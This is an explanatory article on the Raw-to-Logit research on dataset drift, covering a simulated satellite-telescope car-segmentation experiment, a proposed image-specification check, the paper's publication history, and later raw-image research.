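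The team trained a separate network for each combination of telescope settings. It measured accuracy by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and true car regions divided by their combined area, which runs from 0 to 1. On the original drone images, the network reached an IoU of about 0.70. On the simulated images, the mirror's diameter had the strongest effect, and IoU rose steadily as the mirror grew, because a larger mirror produces a sharper image and collects more light. From 600 kilometres, a mirror 0.2 metres wide blurs a point of green light into a disc with a radius of about 2 metres on the ground, more than the width of a car. A 0.5-metre mirror reduces the radius to 0.8 metres and collects about six times as much light.

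Longer exposures seemed to help slightly, but the results varied a lot. A satellite at this altitude moves over the ground at about 7 kilometres per second, so lengthening the exposure from 100 to 500 microseconds collects five times the light but increases the smear from 0.7 to 3.5 metres.

Aversa and colleagues report inconsistent findings on focal length. In one passage, they write that the network is less robust at shorter focal lengths because noise outweighs the better resolution. In another, they report that IoU falls as focal length increases. A longer focal length improves resolution but also increases noise, because doubling it spreads the same light over four times the area. So "shorter" in the first passage is probably a slip.

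Based on such results, the team proposes giving each model a specification with a best value and a permitted range for properties such as blur and illumination. Software would check every incoming image against this specification. An image too sharp for the model could be blurred to fit, while one that is too dark might have to be rejected. The proposal has a similar purpose to the search for harmful processing settings in the data-models paper, but covers the optics and sensor as well as the processing.

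However, the experiment measures the performance a telescope design allows, not drift. Each network trained and ran on images with the same simulated settings, so the scores don't show how a network trained for one telescope would perform on images from another. The study also includes no image from a real satellite, so it cannot establish how closely the simulation matches one. Aversa's thesis summarises a later account, in which the team checked the simulation against the target's sensor and optical calibration. For confidentiality, the University of Glasgow's public copy omits the chapter containing that account.

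### Publication and later research

The project was first released as Lens to Logit in 2021 and changed its name several times afterward. One version of the code page is titled *Dataset Drift Controls Using Raw Image Data and Differentiable ISPs*, followed by "From Raw to Logit". By September 2022, a manuscript under review had nearly its final title, and a preprint followed in November. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* reviewed the paper on the public platform OpenReview. The journal asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of its readers would be interested, but doesn't require a result to be important.

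Oala and colleagues also presented the work at two workshops of the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, one on spurious correlations and one on differentiable methods. Their short version refers readers to the journal for the full paper. Aversa's 2024 thesis presents the same experiments. These publications brought the work to new audiences but did not add an independent test.

Aversa and Oala also worked on generating artificial images of lung-cancer tissue. In the thesis, Aversa explains that they did this because modelling how a camera acquires images cannot make up for kinds of tissue missing from the training data. Oala has since worked on standards for datasets in general, through the *Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research* (DMLR) and Croissant, a common format for describing datasets so that software can load them.

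Outside researchers appear to have made little use of the paper. No outside group seems to have repeated any of its experiments or used Raw-Microscopy or Raw-Drone to test the paper's claims. A citation would not show that someone had checked the results, because researchers can cite the paper just for its datasets or its definition of drift.

Research on raw images has continued, but on other questions. Gamrian's *Beyond RGB* and the RAWDet-7 benchmark study object detection from raw data, so they are relevant to whether networks can do without conventional processing. They do not test whether simulated changes in processing predict a network's accuracy at a second laboratory. The webcam experiment by Brown, Nguyen and Raj comes closer to testing this, but it changed whole cameras rather than only the processing.

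*Learning Joint Denoising, Demosaicing, and Compression from the Raw Natural Image Noise Dataset* (2025) supports part of the case for raw data. It reports that denoising raw data before the camera's other processing took four to sixteen times fewer operations and worked across different sensors and processing workflows. The goal was better-looking images and smaller files, so the result does not show that a classifier would be more accurate. The study also describes noise patterns as specific to each sensor, so a recognition system working directly on raw images could still fail when the sensor changed, even though it would avoid drift caused by the ISP.
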